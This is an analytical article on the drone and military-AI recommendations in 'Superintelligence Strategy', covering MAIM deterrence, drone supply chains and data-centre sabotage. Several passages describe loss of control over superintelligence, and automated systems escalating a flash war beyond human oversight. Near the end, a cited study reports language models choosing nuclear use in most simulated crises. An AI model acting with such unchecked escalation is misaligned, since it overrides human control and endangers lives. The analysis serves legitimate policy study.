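# The call in "Superintelligence Strategy" for military AI and domestic drone production

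## What does the strategy ask states to do with drones and military AI?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) urges states, in the near term, to secure a reliable supply of drones, bring AI carefully into command and control, and use AI in offensive cyber operations. Command and control means the people, procedures and systems through which commanders gather information, make decisions and give orders. The military advice fills about a page of a paper mostly concerned with a larger danger, a race between great powers to build AI far beyond human ability. It is part of the paper's explanation of how states should compete without racing to build such AI.

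Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on AI risk research and policy. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. When the paper came out, Alexandr Wang was chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers. The three wrote the paper in two versions, a ten-page Standard Version for general readers and a 32-page Expert Version with an appendix of frequently asked questions. They posted the Expert Version on 7 March 2025 and revised it on 14 April.

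Hendrycks explained the timing later that month on a Lawfare podcast (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*). AI reasoning models were improving quickly, and he wanted policymakers to have a plan ready when they began looking for one. China had also come much closer to the United States in AI, so a strategy that relied on a long American lead looked weaker to him than it had a year earlier.

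### Superintelligence, deterrence and nonproliferation

"Superintelligence Strategy" defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The Washington Times (2025) quoted a plainer version from Hendrycks, "smarter than all people at basically all things." That is a higher bar than artificial general intelligence, which usually means a system able to do the intellectual work of a typical person. On the podcast, Hendrycks described how AI able to do AI research could lead to superintelligence. A company with some 200 researchers could run 100,000 copies of such a system, each working around the clock at a hundred times human speed. Superintelligence could also upset nuclear deterrence, which works today because each great power could still retaliate after a first strike. Superintelligent weapons research might yield missile defences good enough to stop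 the retaliation, or sensors that expose submarines at sea. The first state to reach superintelligence would hold what the paper calls a strategic monopoly, meaning complete dominance over its rivals, including the power to cancel their nuclear deterrent.

"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, a name that echoes the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If a state close to superintelligence keeps control of the system, its rivals face domination. If it loses control, every state is in danger, including itself. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project in either case, and they have the means to do so, from covert operations that spoil a training run to physical attacks on data centres. A government that expects such sabotage has good reason not to pursue superintelligence.

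Much of the strategy is prediction. Oscar Delaney, a researcher who restates the argument in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, takes its core to be a forecast that great powers will forcibly prevent rivals from racing to superintelligence. Hendrycks told Lawfare that he was describing where the world might arrive, and that he did not claim Beijing already thought in these terms. *Superintelligence Strategy* also advises governments to tell one another in advance how they would escalate, to open their data centres to some scrutiny and to build them far from cities. Hendrycks explained that the least violent way to stop a data centre may be to disable the power plant beside it, and that this would be much more provocative if the plant also supplied a city.

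Readers questioned the mechanism of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) as soon as Hendrycks announced *Superintelligence Strategy* on the forum LessWrong, in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (2025). One commenter objected that cyberattacks rarely disable anything for more than days or weeks, and that American companies spread their computing over dozens of large sites. Another replied that a government facing an existential threat would have no reason to limit itself to cyberattacks. That reply is fair, since the paper does include physical attack among the options, but it also means that MAIM may depend on threats much more violent than the word "malfunction" suggests.

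"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that threats of sabotage cannot reliably restrain terrorists and rogue states, so its second pillar, nonproliferation, deals with them through three kinds of control. Compute security means tracking high-end AI chips through inventories, inspections and location features on the chips, much as governments track fissile material. Information security means protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI system, from theft. AI security means building in safeguards so that models refuse to help with, for example, a biological weapon. Great powers can cooperate on all three because none of them gains when a terrorist group obtains such a weapon. In his LessWrong post, Hendrycks called it "worth considering" whether to deny chips to a powerful rival state as well, but said this was not the paper's focus. Nonproliferation in this sense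 leaves the United States and China free to arm themselves with AI.

### The Multipolar Strategy and its rivals

Competitiveness, the third pillar, covers military strength, economic security, law for AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf) and political stability. "Superintelligence Strategy" calls its overall plan the Multipolar Strategy. Hendrycks compared the plan to Cold War policy for The Washington Times. He said the United States then had deterrence, nonproliferation and containment of the Soviet Union, and that with China the third of these "largely looks like strategic competition."

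Section 3.4 of the Expert Version compares this strategy with three others. Under a hands-off strategy, governments would place no restrictions on AI developers, chip sales or model releases. The authors reject this on security grounds, since adversaries and terrorists could then obtain the same systems as everyone else. A moratorium would halt development, either immediately or when a dangerous capability appears. The authors object to this partly for military reasons. Armed forces want some of the capabilities that would trigger the halt, such as hacking, and without a way to verify compliance, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

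*Superintelligence Strategy* argues at most length against the monopoly strategy, whose best-known form is an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. The paper's appendix cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, as a proponent of strategic monopoly. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner (2024) argued that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage within years, partly because robot factories would multiply and produce missile interceptors by the million and drones by the billion. *Superintelligence Strategy* does not dispute that the gains would be enormous, but it predicts that rivals would wreck the project before it succeeded. Satellites would find the data centres. Many researchers at American laboratories have family in rival states, and many would fail a security clearance, so a project sealed against foreign spies would lose much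 of its workforce.

In Aschenbrenner's strategy, whoever built superintelligence first would gain a vast drone force. Under the Multipolar Strategy, a state gives up trying for a monopoly and builds drones with the industry it already has. Hendrycks made the same point in passing on the podcast, listing drones, robotics and AI chips among the areas where rivals could safely compete.

### The three military imperatives

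"Superintelligence Strategy" opens its chapter on competitiveness with military strength, in Section 6.1 of the Expert Version. It holds that armies gain less from inventing a technology than from putting it to use, and illustrates this with the history of the tank. Putting a technology to use means spreading it through a force's equipment, training and organisation, a process scholars call military diffusion. The paper derives its three short-term imperatives from this idea.

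"Superintelligence Strategy" calls for a reliable drone supply chain, because a state that buys drones or their parts from a rival may lose access to them in a war. Such a supply chain would not have to be domestic, since allies can make motors and batteries too. Elsewhere, however, the paper refers to domestic manufacture, which is more demanding because a government would have to support an industry, possibly at higher prices, as well as place orders.

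"Superintelligence Strategy" is more cautious about command and control than about weapons. Its executive summary calls for "adopting AI-enabled weapons" but "carefully integrating AI into command and control". A targeting aid on a single drone affects one engagement, while software that sorts intelligence for a headquarters, ranks threats and proposes responses can shape a whole campaign. If that software works faster than officers can follow, it also adds to the risk of a flash war, in which automated systems start or escalate fighting before humans can intervene. The paper still recommends the integration, which it calls "increasingly essential for military strength", and urges caution only in how militaries carry it out.

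The third imperative, AI in cyber offence, is the most closely tied to the rest of the strategy. MAIM depends on a credible threat to disable a rival's AI project, and cyberattack is Hendrycks's preferred form of sabotage because it is less escalatory than a missile strike. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a Time article by authors of the paper, calls for larger American cyberattack capabilities and closer surveillance of rival AI programmes as part of building the deterrent. Under the limits set in the chapter on MAIM, sabotage should follow a ladder of escalation that both sides understand, and it should spare cities.

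The other two imperatives have no such role. If MAIM works at all, it could work between two states that have no drones and use no AI in their military headquarters. The case for these two imperatives has to rest on ordinary military competition, which would exist even if nobody were close to superintelligence.

### How much weight the recommendation carries

"Superintelligence Strategy" gives military AI fairly high priority and drones less. Its executive summary mentions AI-enabled weapons and command and control in one sentence but leaves out drones. The recap of the three pillars at the end of that summary reduces competitiveness to "investing in domestic chip manufacturing" and doesn't mention the armed forces. Drones do appear in section 3.4, which lists domestic drone manufacturing alongside chip manufacturing as a way to protect economic and military power, and again at the end of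 chapter 6. The drone recommendation was also considered important enough to include in the ten-page Standard Version, which is meant for the widest audience and calls for domestic supply chains for "AI chips and drones".

In chapter 6, however, "Superintelligence Strategy" treats dependence on Taiwan for AI chips as the most important problem in competitiveness, ahead of drones. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips used for AI, and an invasion or blockade could cut off the supply. The Time article also puts chips first. It asks for resilient supply chains for "military tech and computing power", then immediately discusses Taiwan, and does not mention drones.

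Summaries from Hendrycks and the organisation he leads, the Center for AI Safety, differ in emphasis. The Center's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* lists military AI first among the priorities for competitiveness, ahead of chip manufacturing, and describes it as AI-enhanced weapons, intelligence systems and AI-assisted command structures. This list also omits drones. The Center's advocacy arm began its summary of the same pillar with domestic chip manufacturing. Hendrycks's LessWrong post highlighted several arguments, including the case for tracking chips and the case against a Manhattan Project, but did not include military adoption or drones among them.

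The Expert Version also tells readers, at the end of section 4.2 in the chapter on MAIM, that they may skip chapter 6, but it doesn't say the same of the pages on deterrence. Neither chapter 6's table matching threats with responses nor the appendix proposing metrics for the strategy's progress includes a military measure. A defence ministry that took the advice would have to decide for itself how many drones its industry should be able to build in a year, how much foreign content it could tolerate in them, and what would count as careful integration of AI at a headquarters. The last would be the hardest to settle, because officials can at least count output and foreign parts.

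### The authors' interests

All three authors have ties to the technology industry, and some of those ties bear on the advice. Scale AI, which Wang led, was working with the US government when the paper appeared. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month, the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, had made the company a partner for evaluating AI models. The same issue presented a joint paper by the Center and Scale AI on whether models lie under pressure, so Hendrycks's organisation and Wang's company also worked together outside "Superintelligence Strategy". Hendrycks told Lawfare that he advises an AI company. The automatic transcript garbles its name, but a commenter on his LessWrong post described him as safety adviser to xAI, which Elon Musk founded.

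The military ties are the most relevant to section 6.1. Press reports have connected Schmidt with drone companies, and Scale AI under Wang with defence contracts. Such interests would give two of the three authors a financial stake in the purchases they recommend, Schmidt through drones and Wang through military software.

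## Why would a state need its own drones and AI-equipped forces?

Hendrycks and colleagues give three reasons: states gain more from adopting a technology than from inventing it, manufacturing capacity limits how fast even a superintelligence could change the military balance, and China could withhold the parts that most small drones contain. Only the last reason is specific to drones.

### Adoption and invention

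"Superintelligence Strategy" uses the history of the tank to show that a state can pioneer a breakthrough and still fall behind. Britain first sent tanks into battle in the First World War, but Germany adopted them more systematically in the Second. Germany massed its tanks in armoured divisions, put radios in them and supported them from the air, which helped it defeat France in 1940. But it lost the war to the Soviet Union and the United States, whose factories built far more tanks. The example therefore supports the argument about factories at least as well as the one about adoption.

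The paper cites political scientist Michael Horowitz's 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power* for the general claim. Horowitz's cases are battlefleets, aircraft carriers, nuclear weapons and suicide bombing, so the tank example is the paper's own. His adoption-capacity theory holds that how an innovation spreads depends on money and on an organisation's capacity to change. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's summary of the book, also titled *The Diffusion of Military Power*, describes that capacity in terms of recruiting, training and operations.

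Aircraft carriers required a great deal of money and organisational change, and most navies never tried to match the American fleet. They allied with the United States or bought submarines and anti-ship missiles instead. Suicide bombing required so much organisational change that older groups with settled methods, such as the Provisional IRA, did not adopt it, while al-Qaeda did. Nuclear weapons cost enormous sums but required little reorganisation, and even a crude arsenal made its owner powerful.

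Small drones are cheap enough for most states to afford. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, Horowitz said that almost everyone can now strike precisely at low cost, a condition he calls "precise mass". If so, drones are unlikely to give any state a lasting lead, because its rivals can buy them too. The case for having them becomes defensive, since a force without drones will face forces that have them. AI in command and control is harder to adopt because it changes what officers do. Hendrycks and colleagues seem to agree. In a table that separates well-defined technical problems from open-ended ones, they list designing military drones as well-defined and adapting military organisations to AI as open-ended.

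Horowitz, who worked on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon under President Biden, applied the same reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI). He told ChinaTalk that people who expect AGI to transform war make two doubtful assumptions. They assume that it will arrive at a single moment and bring a sudden jump in capability, and that a technical breakthrough amounts to government adoption. He worried that American companies would lead in AI while bureaucracy and budgeting slowed their government's adoption of it, and that China might develop the technology later but adopt it faster. He said a system equivalent to 10,000 tireless Einsteins would still produce many breakthroughs, perhaps in batteries, materials or ways to find submarines, but nobody could know in advance which would come when.

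This weakens the idea that superintelligence would be decisive, though how much depends on the weapon. A cyberweapon that could shut down a rival's infrastructure would resemble nuclear weapons in Horowitz's theory, because a small unit could use it without reorganising the armed forces. A national missile defence would be more like an aircraft carrier, because it would be expensive and depend on trained crews and tested procedures.

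The argument is also hard to reconcile with MAIM, the paper's own theory of deterrence. If a strategic monopoly took years to build after the breakthrough, rivals would have longer to sabotage it but also more reason to wait and try to catch up. Horowitz thought a state would start a war over AGI only if it were almost certain that coming second meant defeat. This doesn't weaken the case for conventional forces, because they matter for longer if superintelligence changes the battlefield slowly.

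### Factories and superintelligence

"Superintelligence Strategy" gives the example of a missile-defence shield good enough to stop a nuclear retaliation. A superintelligence might design the shield, but a state would still have to manufacture the interceptors and sensors, install them and test whether they worked together. It would need a great many of them, since a handful of warheads could destroy several cities. The paper argues that the speed of this work "may still rely on a nation's preexisting industrial capacity".

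Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to remove that limit because robot factories would multiply. In *Situational Awareness*, the essay series that includes *The Free World Must Prevail*, he finds it plausible that the leading economy would grow by tens of percent a year and that its factories could make thousands of interceptors for every opposing missile. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. He credits the coalition with a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology.

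Yet an industrial head start would still matter in the world Aschenbrenner describes. An economy growing at 30% a year doubles in a little over two and a half years, so if two states both grew at that rate and one began with twice the factories, the other would stay more than two and a half years behind. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could be decisive, so he can hardly dismiss a similar lead in production. The Gulf War is also an awkward precedent, because coalition troops already had their weapons and had trained with them.

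Aschenbrenner admits that unknown frictions could slow things down. His better reply is that the first superintelligences might cripple older armed forces by hacking, even before these AIs were widely deployed. Factory capacity would not limit such an attack. The point made in "Superintelligence Strategy" therefore holds for weapons that must be built in quantity, but not for software.

The argument also supports building general industrial capacity more than it supports building drones. A plant that assembles quadcopters cannot easily switch to missile interceptors. Motors, magnets and batteries are more versatile because robots also need them. A state that hoped to build Aschenbrenner's robot factories would want to be making these parts already. China currently dominates their production.

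### The supply chain of a small drone

China supplies about 80% of the world market for small multirotor drones, counting both complete aircraft and parts, according to Tollast's *Drones* (2025), a Royal United Services Institute paper. War on the Rocks' *At a Glance* (2026) divides a quadcopter into eight groups of components: airframe, data link, payload, flight stack (the hardware and software that fly it), battery, camera, rotors and motors, and navigation. Dependence on China varies considerably among these groups and is often greatest for the materials.

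Motors are the clearest case. Each small motor holds roughly 5 to 15 grams of neodymium-iron-boron magnets. *The Drone Supply Chain War*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimates that China makes about 90% of the world's sintered magnets. Rare earths mined elsewhere often go to China for finishing, so opening a mine does not by itself end the dependence on China. But a million four-motor drones would need only 20 to 60 tonnes of magnets, which a government could stockpile.

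Battery supply depends more on refining than on mining, and China processes about two-thirds of the world's lithium and more than 70% of the graphite used in battery anodes. Tollast found that Chinese flight controllers and sensors are very common in the war in Ukraine. Thermal cameras depend on germanium, and China restricts its export. Airframes depend less on China. The raw material for their carbon fibre comes mainly from Japan, the United States and China, but according to CSIS, producers cannot expand quickly in an emergency.

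### Chinese export restrictions

Beijing has already used its position as a supplier of drone parts. It withheld batteries from Skydio, an American drone maker, in December 2024, and by late 2025 it was limiting Ukraine's access to magnets while more drone parts flowed to Russia, according to Tollast.

China has suspended some of its broader restrictions under a deal between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump. It introduced export controls on certain rare earths in April 2025 and greatly widened them in October, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). On 9 November 2026, China extended the suspension of the newer controls by only two months, to 10 January 2027. The extension also covers lithium battery technology, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026).

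A separate Chinese rule from 2024 bars most exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States and tightens checks on graphite. China has also suspended this rule until 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). But it still bans exports of dual-use goods, meaning those with both civilian and military uses, to American military users or for military purposes, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

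China has also revised its export rules for drones themselves. Since 18 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence for specified autopilots, engines, technologies and complete aircraft, according to Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026). Chen (2026) explains in *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* that the revision tightens control of higher-risk items but eases exports of some common civilian products. Licensing lets Beijing decide on each militarily useful shipment without stopping ordinary trade.

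The vulnerability is real, but restrictions have not so far stopped Ukraine from building drones in quantity. It made about two million in 2024, and Tollast thinks Chinese limits may not threaten its approach in the near term. He is more worried about NATO countries, which would struggle to replace parts once shortages began. A war against China would be a much harder test than Ukraine has faced, because Chinese suppliers could stop selling altogether.

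### Assembly, components and allies

A drone industry can be called domestic and still depend on foreign parts. Ukraine's own industry made 96.2% of the drones that its forces used in 2024, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 CSIS study by Kateryna Bondar. Yet CSIS's supply-chain paper finds Chinese materials or components in nearly every drone on both sides. Domestic assembly protects Ukraine from a ban on finished drones but does little if the magnets stop arriving.

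The next step is domestic components, and the United States has made some progress towards them. A 2020 defence act bars the Pentagon from buying drones with Chinese flight controllers, radios, cameras or gimbals (the mounts that steady a camera). War on the Rocks credits the ban with creating a strong group of American suppliers and counts 17 companies that make flight stacks. But a loophole in the government's system of approved drones allowed Chinese motors until shortly before that count was published in June 2026. Many suppliers also certify their own compliance. An American-made motor may still contain Chinese magnets, which the Pentagon could easily miss because it knows little about the suppliers far below its main contractors.

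Complete self-sufficiency would be expensive. Tollast reports that some non-Chinese components cost up to ten times as much as their Chinese equivalents, and an executive at an American drone firm told him that Ukrainian prices would be hard to match without far larger production runs. He favours alliances that jointly make parts as well as assemble aircraft. CSIS proposes dividing the work by material, with Australia supplying rare earths, Japan and South Korea supplying carbon fibre, and Canada supplying refined graphite and lithium. It also recommends modest reserves of magnets and battery materials.

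Buying from allies addresses the risk raised in "Superintelligence Strategy" that parts could be "withheld or disrupted at a decisive juncture", as long as the ally can still ship them. This is a serious concern with Taiwan, a growing supplier of drones to Poland, because a blockade would stop its exports of drone parts as well as chips. For most states, combining allied factories with stockpiles seems better than making everything at home.

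### What AI adds to a drone

The best-known evidence that AI improves drones comes from Bondar's CSIS study of Ukraine. It concerns first-person-view drones, small aircraft that a pilot flies by watching live video from an onboard camera. Jamming often cuts the radio link just before impact. With AI-assisted guidance, the pilot picks a target and software on the drone steers the last stretch by tracking the target's image, so losing the link matters much less. Bondar reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from about 10–20% to about 70–80%, so one or two drones can do the work of eight or nine. Training takes between half an hour and a day.

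The figures come from interviews with people at several Ukrainian military organisations and companies, who agreed on them. But some of those companies sell the technology, and Bondar did not test it by having similar pilots attack similar targets with and without it. "Success" is also loosely defined, since the software usually brings the drone within a "reasonable radius" of the target, which may disable a tank without destroying it.

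How much AI raises the success rate of drone strikes depends on how well pilots do without it. Bondar's interviewees put the rate for skilled pilots at 30–50% without AI. The Christian Science Monitor cited a Ukrainian official who gave the same range in 2024 for most units, and as low as 10% for new pilots. Shashank Joshi, defence editor of The Economist, told ChinaTalk that elite units reach 70–75% unaided and that AI guidance achieves more than 80%. On those numbers, AI mainly lets an average pilot perform like an excellent one. RBC-Ukraine reported that all of the first ten test launches with one module hit their targets, but that a brigade using it in combat succeeded with only about half of its first 20 strikes.

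The cost of a hit is the price of the drone and any guidance module divided by the success rate. A typical Ukrainian or Russian drone costs $500, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Beyond the Gauntlet*. At a 15% success rate, each hit costs about $3,300. If a $300 guidance module raised the success rate to 75%, each hit would cost about $1,070. The $300 price is an assumption. The module that Bondar priced costs $50 to $100, while the Pentagon paid $50 million for 33,000 more capable ones, according to DroneXL (2025), or about $1,500 each.

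| Success without AI | Success with AI | Module price | Cost per hit without AI | Cost per hit with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 75% | $100 | $3,300 | $800 |
| 15% | 75% | $300 | $3,300 | $1,070 |
| 15% | 75% | $1,500 | $3,300 | $2,700 |
| 40% | 75% | $300 | $1,250 | $1,070 |
| 40% | 50% | $300 | $1,250 | $1,600 |

For an average pilot under heavy jamming, even the expensive module pays for itself. For a better pilot the saving is small, and it becomes a loss if the AI's success rate is only 50%. These calculations exclude the warhead's cost, the crew's time and the danger to the crew of repeated attempts. Including them would favour the more accurate drone.

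The more expensive the airframe, the stronger the case for adding guidance. If replacing Chinese parts raised the price of the drone to $2,000, the $300 module would cut the cost of a hit from about $13,300 to $3,100. The paper's two recommendations therefore support each other, because states that pay more for a secure supply have more reason to improve each drone's chance of hitting its target.

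Drones can also avoid jamming without AI. Fibre-optic drones trail a cable that carries the pilot's signals, so they have no radio link to jam. Vivdych reported in *20% to 70%* (2026) that they now make up 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Fibre-optic drones can therefore provide part of the gain that Bondar's interviewees attributed to AI.

Terminal guidance also doesn't, by itself, make a force AI-equipped in the wider sense. CSIS's study has some evidence on intelligence work, which informs command and control. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones, uses AI to pick out the sound of drones and missiles and usually reports them within 12 seconds, with 1.6% false alarms. Its stations cost around $500 each and let Ukraine keep many radars off, and so hidden, until there is something to track. Software also ranks live drone video so that analysts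 watch the busiest feeds first, though the analysts still do most of the classifying and logging themselves.

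## Would more military AI make deterrence and human control weaker?

Building ordinary drones would probably do little harm to nuclear deterrence between great powers. A military build-up carries more risk if it includes defences that shield AI data centres from attack, or command software that works faster than officers can check it. Critics of "Superintelligence Strategy" have focused on MAIM, so most of the case against its military advice has to come from the paper itself.

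### Arms racing

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest in section 5.2 of the Expert Version that superpowers can channel their rivalry into chip production and drone manufacturing. Both sides would survive that competition, whereas the winner of a race to superintelligence might dominate the loser completely.

The security dilemma gives some reason to doubt that building more military AI and drones is safe. When one state arms to protect itself, its neighbours feel less safe and arm in turn. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is sharpest when attack is easier than defence and when states cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Small drones are hard to tell apart in this way, since a drone that can stop an armoured column can also support one in an attack. Most quadcopters fly a few tens of kilometres at best, so a stockpile of them on Taiwan, more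 than 100 kilometres from the mainland, would mainly threaten an invader, but long-range drones based there could also strike the mainland.

*Superintelligence Strategy* makes the problem harder by treating drones as a safe way for states to compete in one chapter and as a possible threat to the balance of power in another. Section 3.1.2 lists "next-generation drones" among the weapons that superintelligence might produce. Six months later, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, listed them again alongside missile defences and destructive cyberweapons in a reply to critics, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025). But they also argued that no single weapon matters as much as the ability to develop and field breakthroughs faster than anyone else. On that view, two states with similar drones remain balanced, and the danger begins when only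 one of them has superhuman engineers.

That distinction separates a superintelligence's drones from today's quadcopters, but there is a wide range of capability between them. In June 2025, Ukrainian agents smuggled more than 100 small drones into Russia on lorries and used them to destroy bombers at several air bases, one of them over 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Some of those bombers can carry nuclear weapons. The raid left Russia's missiles and submarines untouched, so it came nowhere near disarming the country, but it damaged part of a nuclear arsenal using cheap drones and no superintelligence.

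Chips make less sense than drones as an outlet for rivalry, because a state that pulls ahead in AI chips has more of what it needs to train a superintelligence. Competition over chips therefore feeds the race that "Superintelligence Strategy" is meant to prevent. The strategy would have to rely on MAIM to stop the winner from using its chips to train a superintelligence.

*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) accepts that countries are competing to adopt military AI but argues that this competition does not fit the traditional idea of an arms race. It still warns that fear of falling behind could lead armed forces to cut corners on testing. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), an American think tank, considers AI poorly suited to arms control because it is a general-purpose technology that governments cannot count and cap like missiles. This would make it harder to end a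 drone race by treaty. Inspectors could in principle count airframes, but a software update could make a million of them more autonomous overnight.

The best-known critique of the paper comes from Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, a policy research organisation. The objections Mazarr repeats from it in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* all concern sabotage. He does not discuss drones, and he describes competitiveness as "ensuring that others don't get to superintelligence first", which is close to the monopoly strategy that Hendrycks and colleagues reject. His own plan keeps a milder form of competition, in which the United States would invest enough in AI to avoid falling decisively behind, promise not to attack China's AI projects, and show restraint in using any new capabilities AI gave it. The promise would ease the security dilemma over AI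 development but would not reassure Beijing about a large American drone force.

### The military advice if MAIM fails

MAIM requires each side to know roughly how close the other is to superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they can know this. Satellites and spies can track chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms, which are harder to observe. Arnold's example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose release in January 2025 surprised senior American officials. Development may also be spread over many laboratories, and a breakthrough could come too quickly for analysts to report it in time. A government that overestimated its rival's progress might attack a harmless cloud-computing project, or it might fail to act if it underestimated that progress.

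The RAND researchers drew a gloomier conclusion from the same uncertainty. In a passage that Mazarr quotes, they predicted that the two countries would watch each other intensely, often misread each other and perhaps end up in "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also doubted that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

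Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They think agreed inspections could improve visibility, and they cite projections that fully automated AI research would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to respond. They are right that MAIM does not create the uncertainty. But under a doctrine of preventive sabotage, the decision to attack depends on a judgement that intelligence agencies may get wrong, and inspections would help only if governments accepted them before a crisis.

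If MAIM failed, the usefulness of the military advice would depend on how it failed. A secure drone supply and a working command system would be very valuable if one side sabotaged the other by mistake and a conventional war followed. Drones would offer little protection if a rival evaded MAIM and reached superintelligence alone, because, according to "Superintelligence Strategy", that rival could soon field weapons that made existing forces obsolete.

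Another case for military preparation doesn't rely on MAIM. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces, whatever course AI takes. They don't aim to win the AI race or to slow it. Their plan makes military capability more central than "Superintelligence Strategy" does, but it emphasises countering rivals' systems, which need not mean building as many drones as they do.

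### Drones and data centres

Iran was the first to demonstrate that drones can do the kind of damage MAIM depends on. On 1 March 2026, Iranian Shahed drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, instead counts the Bahrain site among those that drones or missiles hit, and Iran's Fars News Agency called the attack there deliberate, but Amazon told The Record that a drone had struck close by (*Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*). The company confirmed disruption to about 60 of its services in the region.

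Nobody has shown that Iran was trying to slow anyone's AI development. RUSI suggests that Iran wanted to harm the Gulf states and American companies, disrupt daily life and perhaps learn how the sites supported its enemies. RUSI also thinks Iran very probably did not know whether the American or Israeli armed forces were using the sites. The strikes are therefore evidence about the means of sabotage, but provide little evidence about the motive that MAIM assumes.

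The Gulf attacks are quite strong evidence about the means of attacking data centres. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the Financial Times, as Kahn reports, that an attacker can take a data centre offline by destroying some of its chillers, the machines that cool it. Small warheads are enough to destroy outdoor cooling equipment. This partly answers RAND's doubt about hitting hundreds of targets, but distance remains a problem. The Gulf sites were within range of drones launched from Iran, whereas a Chinese drone would have to cross the Pacific or start from a ship, or from a lorry as Ukraine's did. An American strike on Chinese data centres would face similar difficulties, plus air defences.

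The damage also affected people with no part in the war, as banking, payment and delivery apps failed across the region. "Superintelligence Strategy" calls on governments to distinguish dangerous AI projects from data centres that run consumer services, but Iran's strikes show that an attacker may care little about that distinction or be unable to apply it. Military adoption of AI blurs it further. Amazon hosts the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI software for finding targets, and also serves banks. An army that runs its command software in commercial data centres gives an enemy a military reason to bomb them. If some of those buildings also trained advanced AI, the victim might not be able to tell whether a strike was an ordinary act of war or an attempt to cripple its AI programme.

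Defending the sites also creates a problem for MAIM. After the strikes, Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, said that building more data centres in the Middle East might mean giving them missile defence. Mazarr also favours hiding, dispersing and actively defending AI infrastructure. But Hendrycks and Khoja advise states to avoid hardening AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, because MAIM depends on the projects staying vulnerable. A government that bought interceptor drones to protect its data centres from Iran would also be protecting them from sabotage by China, and Beijing could not easily tell which was the main purpose. These defensive systems may weaken the paper's form of deterrence more than any other equipment in a drone build-up.

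### Flash war and human approval

"Superintelligence Strategy" warns in section 3.3.1 of its Expert Version that militaries may cede authority to AI, but section 6.1 advises them to bring AI into command and control. The paper's caution about how to do so reduces the contradiction but does not remove it, because competition creates the pressure to hand over decisions, and the advice comes in a chapter about how to compete. A headquarters that lets software decide can act sooner than one that waits for an officer, so its opponent has reason to delegate too. Delegation is also harder to monitor than a drone race, because satellites can at least photograph factories, while neither side can easily check whether a human still makes the other's decisions.

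The extreme result is a flash war, in which automated systems escalate a clash before people can intervene. Suppose that software guarding a disputed border mistakes a drone's turn for an attack and shoots the drone down. The other side's system treats the loss as the start of hostilities and fires on the launcher, and the first side's system then strikes the base behind that attack. Both programs may be working as designed. Officers on both sides would not learn of the exchange until it had become a battle.

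"Superintelligence Strategy" compares this danger to the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. A fund's automated program began selling about $4.1 billion of futures contracts, and high-speed trading software passed many of them back and forth. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, much of it within minutes. An automatic five-second halt in futures trading helped to stop the slide, prices mostly recovered within half an hour, and exchanges cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices. The comparison shows how programs that are each sensible on their own can together produce a result nobody wanted. It also understates the danger, because armies at war have no shared exchange that could suspend the fighting, and nobody can undo a missile strike.

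There is little evidence on how AI would behave in a crisis. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) cites a King's College London study in which language models resorted to nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises, but it argues that the fear of AI launching nuclear weapons distracts from more realistic threats. The models in the simulations had no real forces to lose, and no government is known to have given a language model authority to use nuclear weapons. The result is still a good reason to keep language models away from such decisions.

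Hendrycks and colleagues propose to require human approval only for severe or escalatory attacks. This would focus limited human attention where mistakes would do the most harm. Rivals can agree on the most extreme case, as Joe Biden and Xi Jinping did in November 2024 when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

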